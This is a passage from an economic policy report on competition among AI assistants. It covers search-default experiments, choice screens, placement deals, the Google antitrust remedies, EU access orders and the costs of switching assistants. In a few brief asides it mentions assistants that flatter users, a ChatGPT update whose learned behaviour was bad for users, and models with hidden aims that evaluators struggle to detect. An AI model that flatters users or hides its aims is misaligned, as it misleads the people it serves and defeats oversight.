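Here φ is the proportion of people who never pay attention. The perceived quality gap, q, is how much better people believe the rival is, and is negative if they think it is worse. The switching cost is c, and S is the proportion of attentive people whose tastes would lead them to choose the rival, given q and c.

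Comparing the groups separates these terms. The active-choice group differed from the control group mainly in facing no switching cost, so comparing them gives c. The paid-trial group differed from the active-choice group in having used Bing, so comparing them shows how experience changes q. The default-change group differed from the paid-trial group in that it was not prompted to choose again, so comparing them gives φ.

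The estimated switching cost was less than half a cent per fortnight, but 34% of people were persistently inattentive (95% confidence interval: 20% to 41%). Before trying Bing, the median Chrome user would have wanted $3.20 to use it for two weeks, compared with $2.99 afterwards. This 21-cent difference affects many choices because so many people are nearly indifferent. If Chrome users valued Bing as people do after trying it, 18% would prefer it, but because 34% are inattentive, only about 12% (0.66 × 18%) would use it.

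The earlier example, with $13.2 million a year at stake, took its share of attentive users from this estimate. Using the ends of the confidence interval instead would give $11.8 million or $16 million. Uncertainty about attention therefore matters much less than uncertainty about how many users can see a safety difference.

The researchers then simulated several changes to the American desktop market. The last column shows the average gain or loss to users, in money.

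| Simulated change | Google's share | Effect per user per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | none |
| No switching costs, inattention or mistaken beliefs | 75.8% | +$5.92 |
| Everyone makes an active choice | 89.1% | +$5.47 |
| Everyone judges the rival correctly | 79.7% | +$0.32 |
| Choice screen on Chrome | 87.6% | +$0.07 |
| Bing is the default everywhere | 50.1% | −$72.93 |
| Bing is the default for two weeks, then a choice screen | 74.1% | +$0.06 |

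Removing all the frictions would raise Bing's share from 11% to 24%. Google would still have three-quarters of the market, so real preference explains most of its lead. Mistaken beliefs explain more of the rest than inattention does, because most inattentive Chrome users would choose Google anyway.

A choice screen on Chrome would add only 1.3 percentage points to Bing's share. If users of Microsoft's Edge browser, where Bing is the default, also had to choose, Google's share would rise slightly overall. In the experiment, 14% of Bing users switched to Google when they had to choose, but that group had only 32 people.

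Making Bing the default everywhere would cut Google's market share by 39 percentage points, but many inattentive people would be stuck with a search engine they strongly dislike. A delayed choice screen, which would have people use Bing for two weeks and then require them to choose a search engine, would avoid most of this harm. It would cut Google's share by 15 points and leave users about as well off as before. The simulation assumes that people would put up with an unwanted search engine for those two weeks rather than change the setting or install another browser.

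The participants were paid survey-takers, who may be unusually willing to change search engine for $10. They were also better educated than most Americans, and all the evidence comes from desktop computers. Defaults may be harder to change on phones. Google estimated in 2016 that if it lost its default position in Apple's Safari browser, it would win back 70% of the lost searches on Macs but only 30% on iPhones. *Competition by Design* (Kandula, Cohney and Mayer, 2026) describes an experiment that changes the default search engine on people's iPhones but reports no results yet.

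Several of the researchers have had ties to Microsoft or Google. Allcott, Castillo and Musolff once worked at Microsoft Research. Gentzkow has consulted for Google in litigation and belonged to a research network that Microsoft funded. Microsoft supplied search data but had no right to review the paper, according to the team's summary on the economics site ProMarket.

### When the results got worse

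One part of the experiment comes close to testing whether users leave when quality falls, which is the central question about market discipline. For half the Google users who could earn $10, the browser extension secretly reversed the order of the ordinary results on every page of a Bing search, so the most relevant link on each page appeared last.

The change made Bing noticeably worse. The click rate on the top result fell by 15 percentage points, from about 24%. People who tried the degraded version still raised their overall rating of Bing, but by only about 0.16 points on the five-point scale, compared with 0.54 for those who had the normal version.

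Yet the degraded version lost few users, if any. When people chose freely after two weeks, Bing's share was 3.4 points lower among those who had seen the reversed results, with a standard error of 2.9. The true effect could plausibly range from a 9-point fall to a 2-point rise. About a third of people who tried Bing stayed with it, so a 3.4-point fall would mean losing roughly one in ten of them, and a 9-point fall more than one in four. The result suggests that a mass departure is unlikely, but it can't show that quality has no effect.

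Low expectations may explain part of the result. Google users had expected Bing's links to be almost as bad as the reversed ones, so the degraded version did not disappoint them much. They were also trying a new product, whereas market discipline depends mostly on what people do when a product they already rely on gets worse. On that question, Allcott and colleagues cite evidence from the American antitrust case against Google, whose internal experiments suggested that it could make its search significantly worse without losing much revenue. Some users may not notice a change of provider. In a small 2015 Google study, 12 of 26 iPhone users did not notice that their searches had secretly moved from Google to Bing.

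Participants in the experiment searched about 11 times a day, so they had many chances to notice that the links were badly ordered. Most AI users would have far fewer chances to notice a safety difference. But a safety failure can be much more serious than a badly ordered list, and people who see one may be more willing to leave.

### Choice screens in practice

European regulators have tested choice screens on a far larger scale. In 2009 the European Commission accused Microsoft of using Windows to extend its power into the browser market. Microsoft settled, and from March 2010 until 2014 it showed European Windows users whose default was Internet Explorer a screen offering a choice of browsers.

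Internet Explorer's share then fell in Europe, but it was falling everywhere as people moved to Firefox and Chrome. To separate the two causes, Vasquez Duque (2023), in *Active Choice vs. Inertia*, compared Europe with similar countries that had no ballot, and found that the ballot accounted for a fall of at most about 2 percentage points. Vasquez Duque (2025), in *The Magical Number 2 (Minus Two)*, used another method and more countries, and estimated the first-year effect at 2.1 points (confidence interval 0.6 to 3.6). Microsoft later failed to show the ballot on one version of Windows for more than a year, but this began after the first year, so it can't explain the small effect.

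The next large test involved Android, Google's operating system for phones. In 2018 the Commission fined Google €4.34 billion, partly for requiring phone makers to install its search engine and browser if they wanted its app store. From April 2019, people who opened the app store after an update saw a list of other search engines and a list of other browsers they could install, as Decarolis, Li and Paternollo describe in an online appendix. In 2020 Google replaced these lists with a choice screen for search engines that appeared when people set up a new Android device. Rivals had to bid at auction for a place on it.

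*Competition and Defaults in Online Search* (Decarolis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that these measures cut Google's share of mobile searches by less than 1 percentage point. DuckDuckGo, a search engine that advertises its privacy, won a place in every EU country in the first two auctions. Its chief executive told Search Engine Land, in *Google's search choice screen had virtually no effect on search market share*, that the first set had been worse than expected "because nothing happened".

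The design was partly to blame, because the screen appeared only on new phones, which most people did not buy in any given year, and the auction could leave out the rival that users were most likely to want. In an earlier draft of their paper, Decarolis, Li and Paternollo (2023) simulated showing the screen on every Android device and, separately, always listing each country's most popular rival. Each change would have reduced Google's share by about 3 percentage points. Both figures are uncertain, because the researchers later revised their main estimates. Even so, neither change would have come close to ending Google's dominance.

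Google's share of searches fell by more than 10 percentage points in both Russia and Turkey. In Russia, a 2017 settlement led to a screen that offered all Android users a choice between Google and two Russian search engines, Yandex and Mail.ru. Google also had to end its exclusive agreements with phone makers, so the screen alone does not explain the drop. Yandex was already popular, and some Russians may have preferred a national company. Turkey had no choice screen, but its competition authority freed phone makers to choose another default, and Huawei chose Yandex. A strong rival and a new default seem to have mattered more than a choice screen.

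Since March 2024, the EU's Digital Markets Act has required choice screens from the largest technology companies. Apple and Google carried out the rule for browsers in very different ways:

| | iPhone | Android |
|---|---|---|
| Who sees the screen | Anyone opening Safari after a system update, on old and new phones | Mainly people setting up a new or reset phone |
| Ways to avoid choosing | A "Not Now" button, until a later version removed it | None |
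| What happens to the old default | In later versions, the chosen browser replaces Safari in the row of apps at the bottom of the home screen | Chrome usually keeps its place there |

*The Effect of Choice Screens on Mobile Browser Usage* (Akesson, Amlani and colleagues, 2026) compared the use of Firefox in the 27 EU countries with its use in 43 others. From 15 months after the rule took effect, daily use was 113% higher on iPhones than it would otherwise have been, and 12% higher on Android. The effect on iPhones grew from 12% in the first month to 43% in the second, 59% in the tenth and 98% in the thirteenth, by which time Apple had introduced the stricter version of its screen. On Android, the effect was close to zero at first and grew gradually.

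Much of the gap between iPhones and Android probably comes from differences in how many people saw a choice screen. Akesson and colleagues roughly estimate that Firefox use rose by between 33% and 68% among Android users who saw one. Mozilla, which develops Firefox, supplied the data and employs two of the seven researchers. The data cover only Firefox.

Vasquez Duque found that the same rule cut Google's search share by 0.56 percentage points and Chrome's browser share by 1.8 points. Firefox gained less than half a point. These results are compatible with those of Akesson and colleagues, because a browser with 0.5% of the market can double its use and gain only half a point. Safari was the default on iPhones, so Chrome may have gained users there while losing them on Android.

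Doubling its users could decide whether a small developer survives, but losing half a point or even 2 points of market share gives the incumbent only a weak reason to change its conduct.

Vasquez Duque thinks the effects are small mostly because people like Google and Chrome. The experiment by Allcott and colleagues suggests another reason: people cannot judge the products on a list if they have never used them. We cannot tell from market shares alone which reason matters more. The effects of the 2024 rule are also uncertain, because they were largest in June rather than right after the March launch, and because critics accused the companies of not complying fully.

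Better-designed choice screens might help. In a simulation of device set-up, Mozilla's *Can browser choice screens be effective* (2023) found that the order of the browsers strongly affected which one people chose. People who saw the screen only after clicking on the pre-installed browser chose that browser much more often than people who saw the screen during set-up. Mozilla benefits from effective choice screens, and Vasquez Duque objects that paid participants look at the screen more carefully than people impatient to use a new phone.

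### A default that users disliked

Firefox shows what can happen when a default is unpopular. In November 2014, Mozilla agreed to replace Google with Yahoo as the default search engine for American Firefox users for five years, according to Reuters' *Yahoo to replace Google as default U.S. Firefox search engine* (2014). The technology news site Mezha, citing Bloomberg, reports that Yahoo promised at least $375 million a year, while Google had offered $276 million.

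The change had an immediate effect. International Business Times reported that Yahoo's share of American desktop searches rose from 10.2% to 11.8% between November and December, while Google's fell from 67% to 65.4%. Google responded by posting instructions for changing the setting back.

Mozilla dropped Yahoo in 2017, two years early, and went back to Google. Mozilla says its users found Yahoo's search quality lacking, and that some switched to Google while others left Firefox. Its former chief executive, Mitchell Baker, testified that Yahoo's service had got worse. According to Mezha's account of the testimony, Yahoo had agreed to show fewer ads but did not do so.

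In this case, users did punish a fall in quality, and some of the punishment fell on the company that had chosen the default. But Firefox users were probably more attentive than most, since many had installed a browser that did not come with their computer. Leaving Firefox was also easy, whereas someone who dislikes the assistant on their phone is much less likely to buy a different phone. Mozilla's account may be one-sided, because Mozilla depends on Google's payments for most of its income and was defending them in court. Firefox was also losing users to Chrome for other reasons in those years.

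### From search engines to assistants

People who stay with ChatGPT may misjudge its rivals, as Google users misjudged Bing. But assistant users experiment more than search users. Four in five of Zou's respondents had tried a second assistant, whereas only 6.6% of participants in the search experiment did more than a tenth of their searches on a non-default engine. Mistaken beliefs may therefore be a smaller obstacle for assistants, although developers replace their models every few months, so what people learn from a trial soon goes out of date.

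Defaults also favour different companies in search and AI. In search, Google was both the usual default and the engine most people preferred. ChatGPT is the most popular AI assistant, but the ones built into phones and software are mostly Gemini, Copilot and Meta AI. The Digital Markets Act's rule on choice screens lists virtual assistants as well as browsers and search engines. If Android users had to choose an assistant, many might move from Gemini to ChatGPT, just as some Bing users moved to Google when they had to choose. A choice screen would help whichever assistant people already knew and liked, which may not be the safest one.

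Switching AI assistants is unlikely to be as effortless as switching search engines. A new search engine works as well on the first day as the old one did, but an assistant may hold years of conversations and a great deal of information about its user.

Users could be less or more inattentive with AI assistants than with search engines and browsers. People who pay for an assistant see a regular charge that may prompt them to reconsider, and many users noticed at once when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. But someone who reads an AI summary above search results may not think of it as an assistant they could replace.

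Even a small obstacle to switching can have a large effect if a product improves as more people use it. In Hovenkamp (2024), in *The Competitive Effects of Search Engine Defaults*, being the default raises a search engine's market share by

σ / (2(t − η))

The switching cost is σ, t measures how much people's tastes differ, and η measures how much the product improves as it gains users. With σ at 0.1 and t at 1, the default gains 5 points if η is 0. If η is 0.8, it gains 25 points, because each user who stays makes the default better and its rivals worse, which leads others to stay.

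For search, this effect seems small. Allcott and colleagues estimate that access to all of Google's data would raise the click-through rate on Bing's top result only from 23.5% to 24.8%, although they call this part of their work speculative. Assistants might gain more, since developers can train models on users' conversations and ratings. But what a model learns this way is not always good for users, as the HH update to ChatGPT showed.

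The search evidence suggests that getting people to try a rival is the most promising way to reduce an incumbent's advantage. But people learn only from what they encounter during the trial. Two weeks with Bing was long enough to find out whether its results were useful. Someone who had ten conversations a day for two weeks with the more dangerous assistant in the earlier comparison would have only a 1.4% chance of seeing it fail seriously. Trials would therefore help an assistant that writes better code, or flatters people more skilfully, much more than one that is less likely to fail dangerously.

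## Placement deals for AI assistants

Many people keep whatever search engine or assistant comes with their phone, so phone and browser makers can charge for placement. In a placement deal, a developer pays one of them for a default or prominent position, such as the search box in a browser, an icon on the home screen, or the button users hold down to open an assistant. The developer hopes to earn more from the extra users than the deal costs.

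Google's search contracts are the best-documented example. They were worth more than $26 billion a year, according to PPC Land's *Google files appeal challenging six year search remedies*. Google pays each partner a share of the advertising revenue from the searches that partner sends. Apple alone received $20 billion in 2022, according to the Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026), filed in its antitrust case against Google. The trial court found that half of all US searches went through default positions under these contracts.

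### Why a safer developer can lose the bidding

How much a developer can offer for default placement depends on how many users the placement brings and how much the developer earns from each. In the earlier example from Hovenkamp's model, a default added 25 percentage points to the market share of a product that improves a lot with use. On 100 million phones, that would be 25 million users. A developer with a margin of $20 a year per user could offer the phone maker up to $500 million a year. A rival that spends $5 more per user on safety, and otherwise earns the same, could offer no more than $375 million. The developer that spends less on safety can win by bidding slightly more than $375 million, and would keep almost $125 million a year.

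To match an offer of $500 million, the safer developer would have to gain about 33 million users from the position instead of 25 million. It might gain that many if people could see that its assistant was safer, but most can't, so the extra spending mainly lowers its bid.

Phone and browser makers do care about quality as well as money. Google's *Appellant-Cross-Appellee's Initial Principal Brief* (2026) points out that Apple judged Microsoft's search engine to be "inferior" as well as "horrible at monetizing advertising". But the trial judge, Amit Mehta, found no evidence that competition for defaults had improved search engines, and found that Google's partners renewed their contracts without seriously considering anyone else. If years of bidding did not improve search results, which people can judge for themselves, competition for AI defaults seems unlikely to improve safeguards that users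 can't evaluate.

Bidding to place AI assistants may favour rich companies even more. Free users can lose a developer money, so only a company with patient investors or profits from another business, such as Google's from search, can afford millions more of them.

Placement deals can harm or help competition. Hovenkamp finds that when a dominant firm's defaults cover most users, the defaults usually leave users worse off and discourage smaller rivals from investing. A narrower default bought by a smaller rival can have the opposite effect. A careful developer that could afford the default on only one brand of phone might gain enough users there to improve its product and compete elsewhere. A ban on all placement deals would remove that option.

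### Who holds the positions in late 2026

Most of the prominent positions for assistants are not for sale, because the developer owns the product in which its assistant appears.

| Position | Who pays whom | Situation in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini on Samsung's Galaxy phones | Google pays Samsung | Payment is legal, but Google cannot demand exclusivity |
| Gemini in Google Search and Gmail | Nobody, as Google owns them | Google decides where Gemini appears |
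| Gemini technology inside Siri | Apple pays Google | In use, but not in the EU |
| Copilot in Windows and Office | Nobody for the position, as Microsoft owns them | Microsoft has merged its consumer app into the business version |
| Meta AI in WhatsApp | Nobody, as Meta owns it | Meta must admit rival assistants in the EU |
| Assistants at work | The employer pays the developer | The employer chooses, and staff may have no say |

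Google pays Samsung "enormous sums" to make Gemini the default assistant on Galaxy phones, according to the American Economic Liberties Project's *Gemini's Rapid Rise Proves Google Antitrust Remedies Must Be Strengthened* (2026). The project campaigns against monopolies and has filed a brief against Google in the appeal.

In the Siri deal, by contrast, Apple pays Google. The companies announced in January 2026 that Google's models would power Siri. The American Economic Liberties Project gives the price as $1 billion, but *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work* (Sharma, 2026) describes a multi-year deal worth several billion dollars, so $1 billion is probably the price for one year.

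Apple presented the result in June. Charlton (2026) reports in *Apple Reveals New AI Architecture Built Around Google Gemini Models* that the two companies developed the models together from the technology behind Gemini, and that Apple adapted them to run on its devices and its own servers. According to *Gemini-Powered Siri* (Pritchard, 2026), the new assistant, Siri AI, uses five such models and is unavailable in the EU. Lovejoy (2026) stresses in *Siri AI is powered by Gemini models, but is not Gemini* that Siri AI remains a separate product from the Gemini assistant.

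This arrangement makes it harder for users to punish the company responsible for a failure. If Siri AI gave someone dangerous advice, they might not know that Google had helped build the model, and they could not tell whether Google's training or Apple's changes were to blame. If Apple pays Google a fixed fee, Google would lose nothing that year when a user stopped using Siri. Only Apple could reduce Google's income from the deal, by choosing another supplier.

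The American Economic Liberties Project suspects that Google is in effect subsidising Apple's choice of Gemini, because Google pays Apple about 20 times as much for search as Apple pays Google for AI. Apple has reasons to stay on good terms with Google, but the comparison alone does not show that either payment depends on the other.

### What the American court ordered

Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. He announced remedies in September 2025 and entered a six-year final judgment that December. The remedies cover AI because he wanted to stop Google from using the same tactics for its AI products as it had for search.

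In its announcement of the ruling, the Department of Justice lists what Google may no longer do in its contracts for Search, Chrome, Google Assistant and the Gemini app:

- refuse a phone maker the Play Store (Google's app store), or any other Google app, unless it gives one of these four products a place on the device
- make payment for one Google app depend on the placement of another
- make payment depend on keeping any of the four in place for more than a year
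- stop a partner from offering a rival search engine, browser or AI product at the same time

Samsung could therefore take Google's money for search, choose a different assistant and keep the Play Store. It could also drop Gemini at the next yearly renewal if the assistant had a serious safety failure. Mehta called the one-year limit a "hard-and-fast termination requirement" (Goodwin, *Judge limits Google’s default search deals to one year*). Neither the one-year limit nor the ban on linking payments clearly applies to Siri AI, since Apple is the one paying and is not installing the Gemini app.

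But Google is still allowed to pay to be the default. Mehta accepted that partners would have a reason to stay with Google "because it can pay more", and that continued payments could weaken the other remedies. He allowed the payments anyway, because a ban might harm phone and browser makers, which could then raise prices or develop fewer new features. He also cited a study suggesting that a ban would hurt users, since most prefer Google.

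Mehta also reasoned that AI companies were in a better financial position to compete with Google than rival search engines had been, and he hoped Google would not outbid them. He is willing to reconsider a ban if competition does not recover.

Google must also share some of its search data with qualified competitors, including AI companies that plan to compete in search, and supply them with search results and text advertisements for five years. An assistant needs fresh search results to answer questions about recent events, so this could make small rivals more useful. The measures would help rivals whether or not they are careful about safety. Sharma expects more from these measures than from the limits on contracts, although a competitor of Google's helped fund the research behind that view.

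### The appeals

Google wants the appeals court to overturn the entire ruling. It argues that it won its defaults "fair and square" by offering better search and more money, and that Apple and Mozilla remained free to promote its rivals. It also says nobody has shown that its partners would have chosen another search engine without the contracts. Even if the ruling stands, Google argues, it should not have to share data and search results with AI companies, because the case concerned search engines.

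The Department of Justice replies that Google proposed applying the limits on its contracts to AI products, and that Mehta had heard ample evidence that chatbots do some of the same work as search engines. The department and the states that joined its case want the appeals court to uphold the other remedies but make Mehta reconsider a ban on payments. They argue that under a 1961 Supreme Court decision, a judge must first decide which remedies would restore competition, and may weigh harm to other companies only when choosing among those. Otherwise, they say, the most entrenched monopolists would get the mildest treatment, because their partners and customers would have the most to lose from any change.

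Outside critics go further. The American Economic Liberties Project wants Google to sell Chrome, which the Justice Department is no longer seeking, and wants a ban on default payments for both search and AI. Tara Pincock, who wrote the Open Markets Institute's brief, objects that Google could "simply keep writing the same checks" that built its monopoly (*Open Markets Urges Appeals Court to Restore Competition in Search*). Vaheesan (2026), who works for the same institute, notes in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* that the judge in a separate case about Google's advertising tools also found that the company had broken the law but declined to break it up.

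The appeals court had not scheduled arguments when the department filed its final brief on 21 October. Both sides had asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*, while the American Economic Liberties Project expected one in early 2027. Google is also disputing how to carry out the existing order and has told the trial court that the enforcers are demanding more than Mehta intended, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

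Even a complete ban on payments by Google would not change most of the positions in the table, because Google does not pay for them. On Galaxy phones, the ban would help whichever company could make Samsung the next best offer, and that company might be no more careful than Google. But the department wants to stop only Google from paying, so smaller developers could still buy the narrow defaults that Hovenkamp thinks can help competition.

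### European access rules

European regulators have tried to open incumbents' products to rivals. In 2025 Meta changed its terms for businesses on WhatsApp, shutting out other companies' assistants and leaving users with only Meta AI. After the European Commission began to investigate, Meta offered to let rivals back in for a fee. The Commission's competition chief, Teresa Ribera, called the fee "not economically sustainable for competitors" (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*).

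On 9 June 2026 the Commission ordered Meta to restore rival AI chatbots' free access to WhatsApp within five working days, according to The Straits Times' *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots for free* (2026). The order lasts until the investigation ends or June 2029, whichever comes first, and Meta risks a fine of up to 10% of its annual revenue if it disobeys. Ribera said the Commission had acted before finishing its investigation because AI markets move fast and rivals might have to leave. Meta said it would appeal, and complained that OpenAI and other very large companies would get for free a service that many European businesses pay for.

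The Commission published its full decision in October. It had rejected Meta's arguments that rivals did not need WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified keeping them out, and that paying the fees gave them meaningful access, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

The order makes it easier to use a rival assistant in WhatsApp, but Meta AI is still built into the app, so people who never think about assistants will still see it first. The order mainly benefits people who already want to use ChatGPT or another assistant without leaving WhatsApp.

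Android raises a similar problem on phones. An assistant that can read the screen, respond to a spoken command and act inside other apps is much more useful than one that can only chat. If Google reserves these abilities for Gemini, a user who prefers a safer assistant has to give them up. In January 2026 the European Commission opened proceedings under the Digital Markets Act to specify how Google must let rival AI services use the Android features available to Gemini. Sharma complains that Google has used its discretion under the same law to undermine rules on sharing search data, so the details of what the Commission specifies matter.

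### How much placement achieves

Gemini's growth suggests that placement is powerful. Its share of the consumer chatbot market rose from 7% in December 2024 to nearly 30% by summer 2026, according to the American Economic Liberties Project. But Google also improved its models and ran large advertising campaigns over the same period, so placement can't account for all of the growth.

Copilot and Meta AI have had no such success, despite being built into software that hundreds of millions of people use. In Zou's survey, about 33% of those who had used Gemini in the past month made it their main assistant, compared with 12% for Copilot and 3% for Meta AI. Claude had no comparable placement, but 21% of its past-month users made it their main assistant.

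Placement seems to be good at getting people to try an assistant but much less good at making them depend on it. That limits what a careless developer can gain by buying placement, since people who find its assistant useless will go elsewhere. But people won't necessarily leave an assistant that is useful and unsafe. An assistant can also do harm without being anyone's main assistant, for example by giving bad medical advice to a person who only occasionally taps its icon in WhatsApp.

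Because Siri AI is not available in the EU, researchers could measure the effect of placement more directly. They could compare how much iPhone owners inside and outside the EU use ChatGPT and other rivals, before and after Apple introduced the new Siri, much as Akesson and colleagues did for browser choice screens. Siri AI is a new product as well as a default, so the comparison would measure the combined effect of the product and its placement.

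### Could device makers demand safety?

A device maker could in principle discipline a developer on safety where individual users fail to. It can hire experts, ask to see confidential test results and move millions of people to another assistant with one decision. In the bidding example, the winning developer would lose 25 million users and almost $125 million a year in profit if the phone maker dropped it. In the earlier example, where individual users had to notice the safety gap and leave by themselves, the developer lost only $13.2 million.

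Choosing the safer bidder might also be cheap for the phone maker, which would give up at most $125 million a year, or $1.25 per phone. A company that sells expensive phones and worries about its reputation might well pay that to avoid a scandal.

There seems to be no public case of a device maker refusing to place an assistant because it failed a safety test. Placement contracts are usually confidential, so some may include safety conditions, but secret conditions would do little to help users compare products.

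The closest example concerns privacy. Apple runs much of Siri AI on its own devices and servers. When it began using Google's servers for some AI features, it added a pop-up for features that send data there (Christoffel, 2026, *Apple adds new popup for AI features that send data to Google*). Apple has advertised privacy for years, and many customers say they care about it. But few people choose a phone because its assistant is less likely to help a stranger commit fraud, so Apple has less reason to spend money on preventing such misuse.

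Device makers can use their app stores to change another company's conduct. Apple removed the social network Parler from its App Store in January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, and let it back that spring once Parler had agreed to stricter moderation. But Parler hid some hateful posts only in its iPhone app and continued to show them elsewhere. An AI developer could likewise give one phone maker a more careful version of its assistant and change nothing for everyone else. Apple was also reacting to a public scandal, whereas a device maker trying to prevent a catastrophe would have to act on test results before anything had gone wrong.

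Device makers would face the same difficulties as METR and other outside evaluators. A phone maker could test how an assistant responds to a teenager in crisis, but would struggle to find out whether the model had hidden aims.

Many of the companies that control these positions would also be judging their own products. Google would have to hold Gemini to the same standard as rival assistants on Android, as would Microsoft with Copilot on Windows. Apple and Samsung could more easily be strict with an outside supplier, though both also earn a lot from Google's search payments.

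A company might also use safety as an excuse to shut out competitors. Google told Mehta that its exclusive contracts helped keep devices secure, and Meta told the Commission that technical pressures justified removing rival assistants from WhatsApp. Neither argument succeeded. A device maker that excluded an assistant on safety grounds would be more convincing if it published the test it used and showed that its own assistant had passed.

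## Switching costs and the use of several assistants

Someone who has tried a rival and prefers it may still have to give something up to move. In its simplest form, the condition for switching is

g × T > C

Here g is how much better off the user expects to be each month with the new assistant, T is the number of months they expect to use it, and C is the switching cost.

Suppose again that assistant A fails seriously in 1 of every 10,000 conversations and assistant B in 1 of every 100,000. A user of A somehow knows both rates, has 100 conversations a month, expects to use B for a year after switching and would pay $200 to avoid a serious failure. Switching would prevent 0.108 failures on average, so it is worth $21.60 to the user. Setting up B takes $3 worth of time. The user would also lose the useful memories A has built up, which are worth $1.50 for each month of use.

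| Time with A | Switching cost if nothing carries over | Switching cost if two-thirds of the memories carry over |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | $12 | $6 |
| 1 year | $21 | $9 |
| 2 years | $39 | $15 |
| 4 years | $75 | $27 |

Without an import tool, the user would leave A during the first year but not after two years. With one, they would still be willing to leave after three years. The cost of switching probably doesn't grow forever, since old memories go out of date.

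A user who expects A to be as safe as B within two months gains only $3.60 by moving, so even someone who joined A a month ago would stay. But a user who would pay $10,000 to avoid a serious failure gains $1,080 by moving, far more than any cost in the table. Stored memories are therefore mainly a barrier for people who see the danger as small or remote.

### Winning customers and then keeping them

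In *Markets with Consumer Switching Costs*, Klemperer (1987) showed that products that are identical before purchase stop being interchangeable once buyers have learned to use one of them or would have to pay to switch. Firms can then earn as much from their existing customers as if they had agreed not to compete. Because those customers will be so profitable, firms compete hard for market share while the market is new.

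In the example, a developer whose users have all been with it for a year could charge almost $21 a year more than an equally good rival without losing them. It could instead keep its price the same and let its assistant become worse by an amount that users value at almost $21 a year, for instance by cutting safety work. A tool that let users move two-thirds of the assistant's memories of them to a rival would reduce this leeway to $9.

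Low introductory prices may compensate customers in advance for some of the later price rises. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2007) argues that competition for new customers can adequately replace ordinary competition, and can even be fiercer. But *The Competitiveness of Markets with Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 1987) found that prices may be higher throughout than if switching were free, because buyers who foresee later price rises respond less to an early discount.

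A low price in the first year can make up for a higher price in the third, but it compensates customers poorly for weaker safeguards later and doesn't compensate third parties at all. New customers also can't check how careful a developer will be once they depend on it.

Existing users have some protection while the market is growing, because a developer offers much the same model to everyone and has to keep it attractive to new users. That protection will weaken as fewer new users arrive, and most Americans who do not use chatbots have no plans to start soon.

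Switching costs can also help small rivals. An incumbent with many captive customers may prefer to keep its prices high and let a small firm take some of the new customers. But Farrell and Klemperer conclude that switching costs discourage firms from going after one another's existing customers, and a safer challenger to ChatGPT would need to go after ChatGPT's existing users.

### What people leave behind

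*Which AI assistant?* (Vonk, 2026), a consumer guide, describes four ways an assistant accumulates information about its user: memory of earlier chats, standing instructions, projects with their own files, and connections to email, documents and calendars. People who leave an assistant also give up their conversation history, any subscription they have already paid for, and their habits. Some lose a companion, as the reaction to GPT-4o's withdrawal showed.

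| What the user has built up | What happens to it in a move |
|---|---|
| Memory | The user can copy it across as text, with some losses |
| Conversation history | Most assistants offer a download, but fewer accept one |
| Standing instructions | The user can copy and paste them |
| Projects and custom assistants | The user has to rebuild them |
| Connected accounts | The user has to authorise each one again |
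| Prepaid subscription | The user may lose the remaining time |
| Habits and attachment | These do not transfer |

Most people can probably learn to use another chatbot with little effort. Engadget's *Here's how to switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing any information* describes the learning curve as slight and saved context as the main challenge. Emotional attachment to an assistant may be the hardest thing to replace. It is likely to be strongest among people who talk to an assistant about their troubles, and some of them have the most to gain from a safer one.

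### What import tools carry over

Anthropic introduced a memory import for Claude in early 2026. According to Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude*, the user pastes a ready-made prompt into their old assistant to get a list of everything it has stored or learned about them. They then paste the list into Claude, which extracts the main points and saves them as separate memories. The tool is free, and Zac Hall notes on the technology site 9to5Mac that the same prompt works for moving between any two chatbots with memory.

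The method depends on the old assistant giving a complete and accurate answer, which the user can't easily check. Anthropic calls the feature experimental and warns that Claude may not import some memories. Claude may also drop personal details unrelated to work, so a programmer's preferences may transfer more reliably than what someone has said about their family or health. Custom versions of ChatGPT don't carry over, and Make Tech Easier advises users to recreate them as Claude projects.

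*Make the switch* (Sanglaji, 2026) announced in March that Google's Gemini would accept whole chat histories as well as memories. Users can search and continue the imported conversations. Google limits each file to 5 gigabytes and excludes work and school accounts (*Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*). Meta also accepts chat files from other services, according to *How to Divorce Your Chatbot* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026).

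Anthropic, Google and Meta all gain if ChatGPT's users can switch easily, while OpenAI has less to gain and more to lose. The Data Transfer Initiative's *The shifting locus of AI portability* (September 2026) noted that a suggestion about portable memory on OpenAI's developer forum had attracted little interest. This fits Farrell and Klemperer's view that dominant firms often profit from incompatibility. But ChatGPT does let people download their chats, and Google's import feature depends on those downloads.

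Moving chat history to another assistant also gives a second company a copy of the user's private conversations. Google uses imported chats to train its models, among other purposes. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American non-profit, has built a tool called Selective Memory that flags conversations about sensitive subjects such as health and money, so that users can remove them before a transfer. The tool runs on the user's own device, but Tech and Social Cohesion points out that it requires installing the programming language Python and reviewing conversations one at a time.

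Some users might be safer starting again with a new assistant than transferring everything from the old one. Anthropic's export prompt asks for the user's instructions on tone and their corrections to the assistant's behaviour. Someone who had taught ChatGPT to agree with them could carry the same instructions to Claude, and a person with delusions could bring along a record that presents the delusions as facts.

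### Legal rights to take data elsewhere

Article 20 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right to receive personal data they have provided to a company, in a format computers can read. They can also ask the company to send it directly to another company where technically feasible. California's privacy law also requires businesses to give consumers their data in portable form, according to New America's *The Data Portability Act*.

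These rights have not made switching easy. The Data Transfer Initiative's *A turning point for AI portability* (2026) reports that downloads are now common but direct transfers remain rare. The initiative is a non-profit that works with technology companies on moving data between services. Britain has a similar right. *Right to data portability*, guidance from the ICO, the country's data-protection regulator, allows a company to meet a request for data by offering a tool to extract it, so a download button can be enough. The user's new provider has no duty to accept the file.

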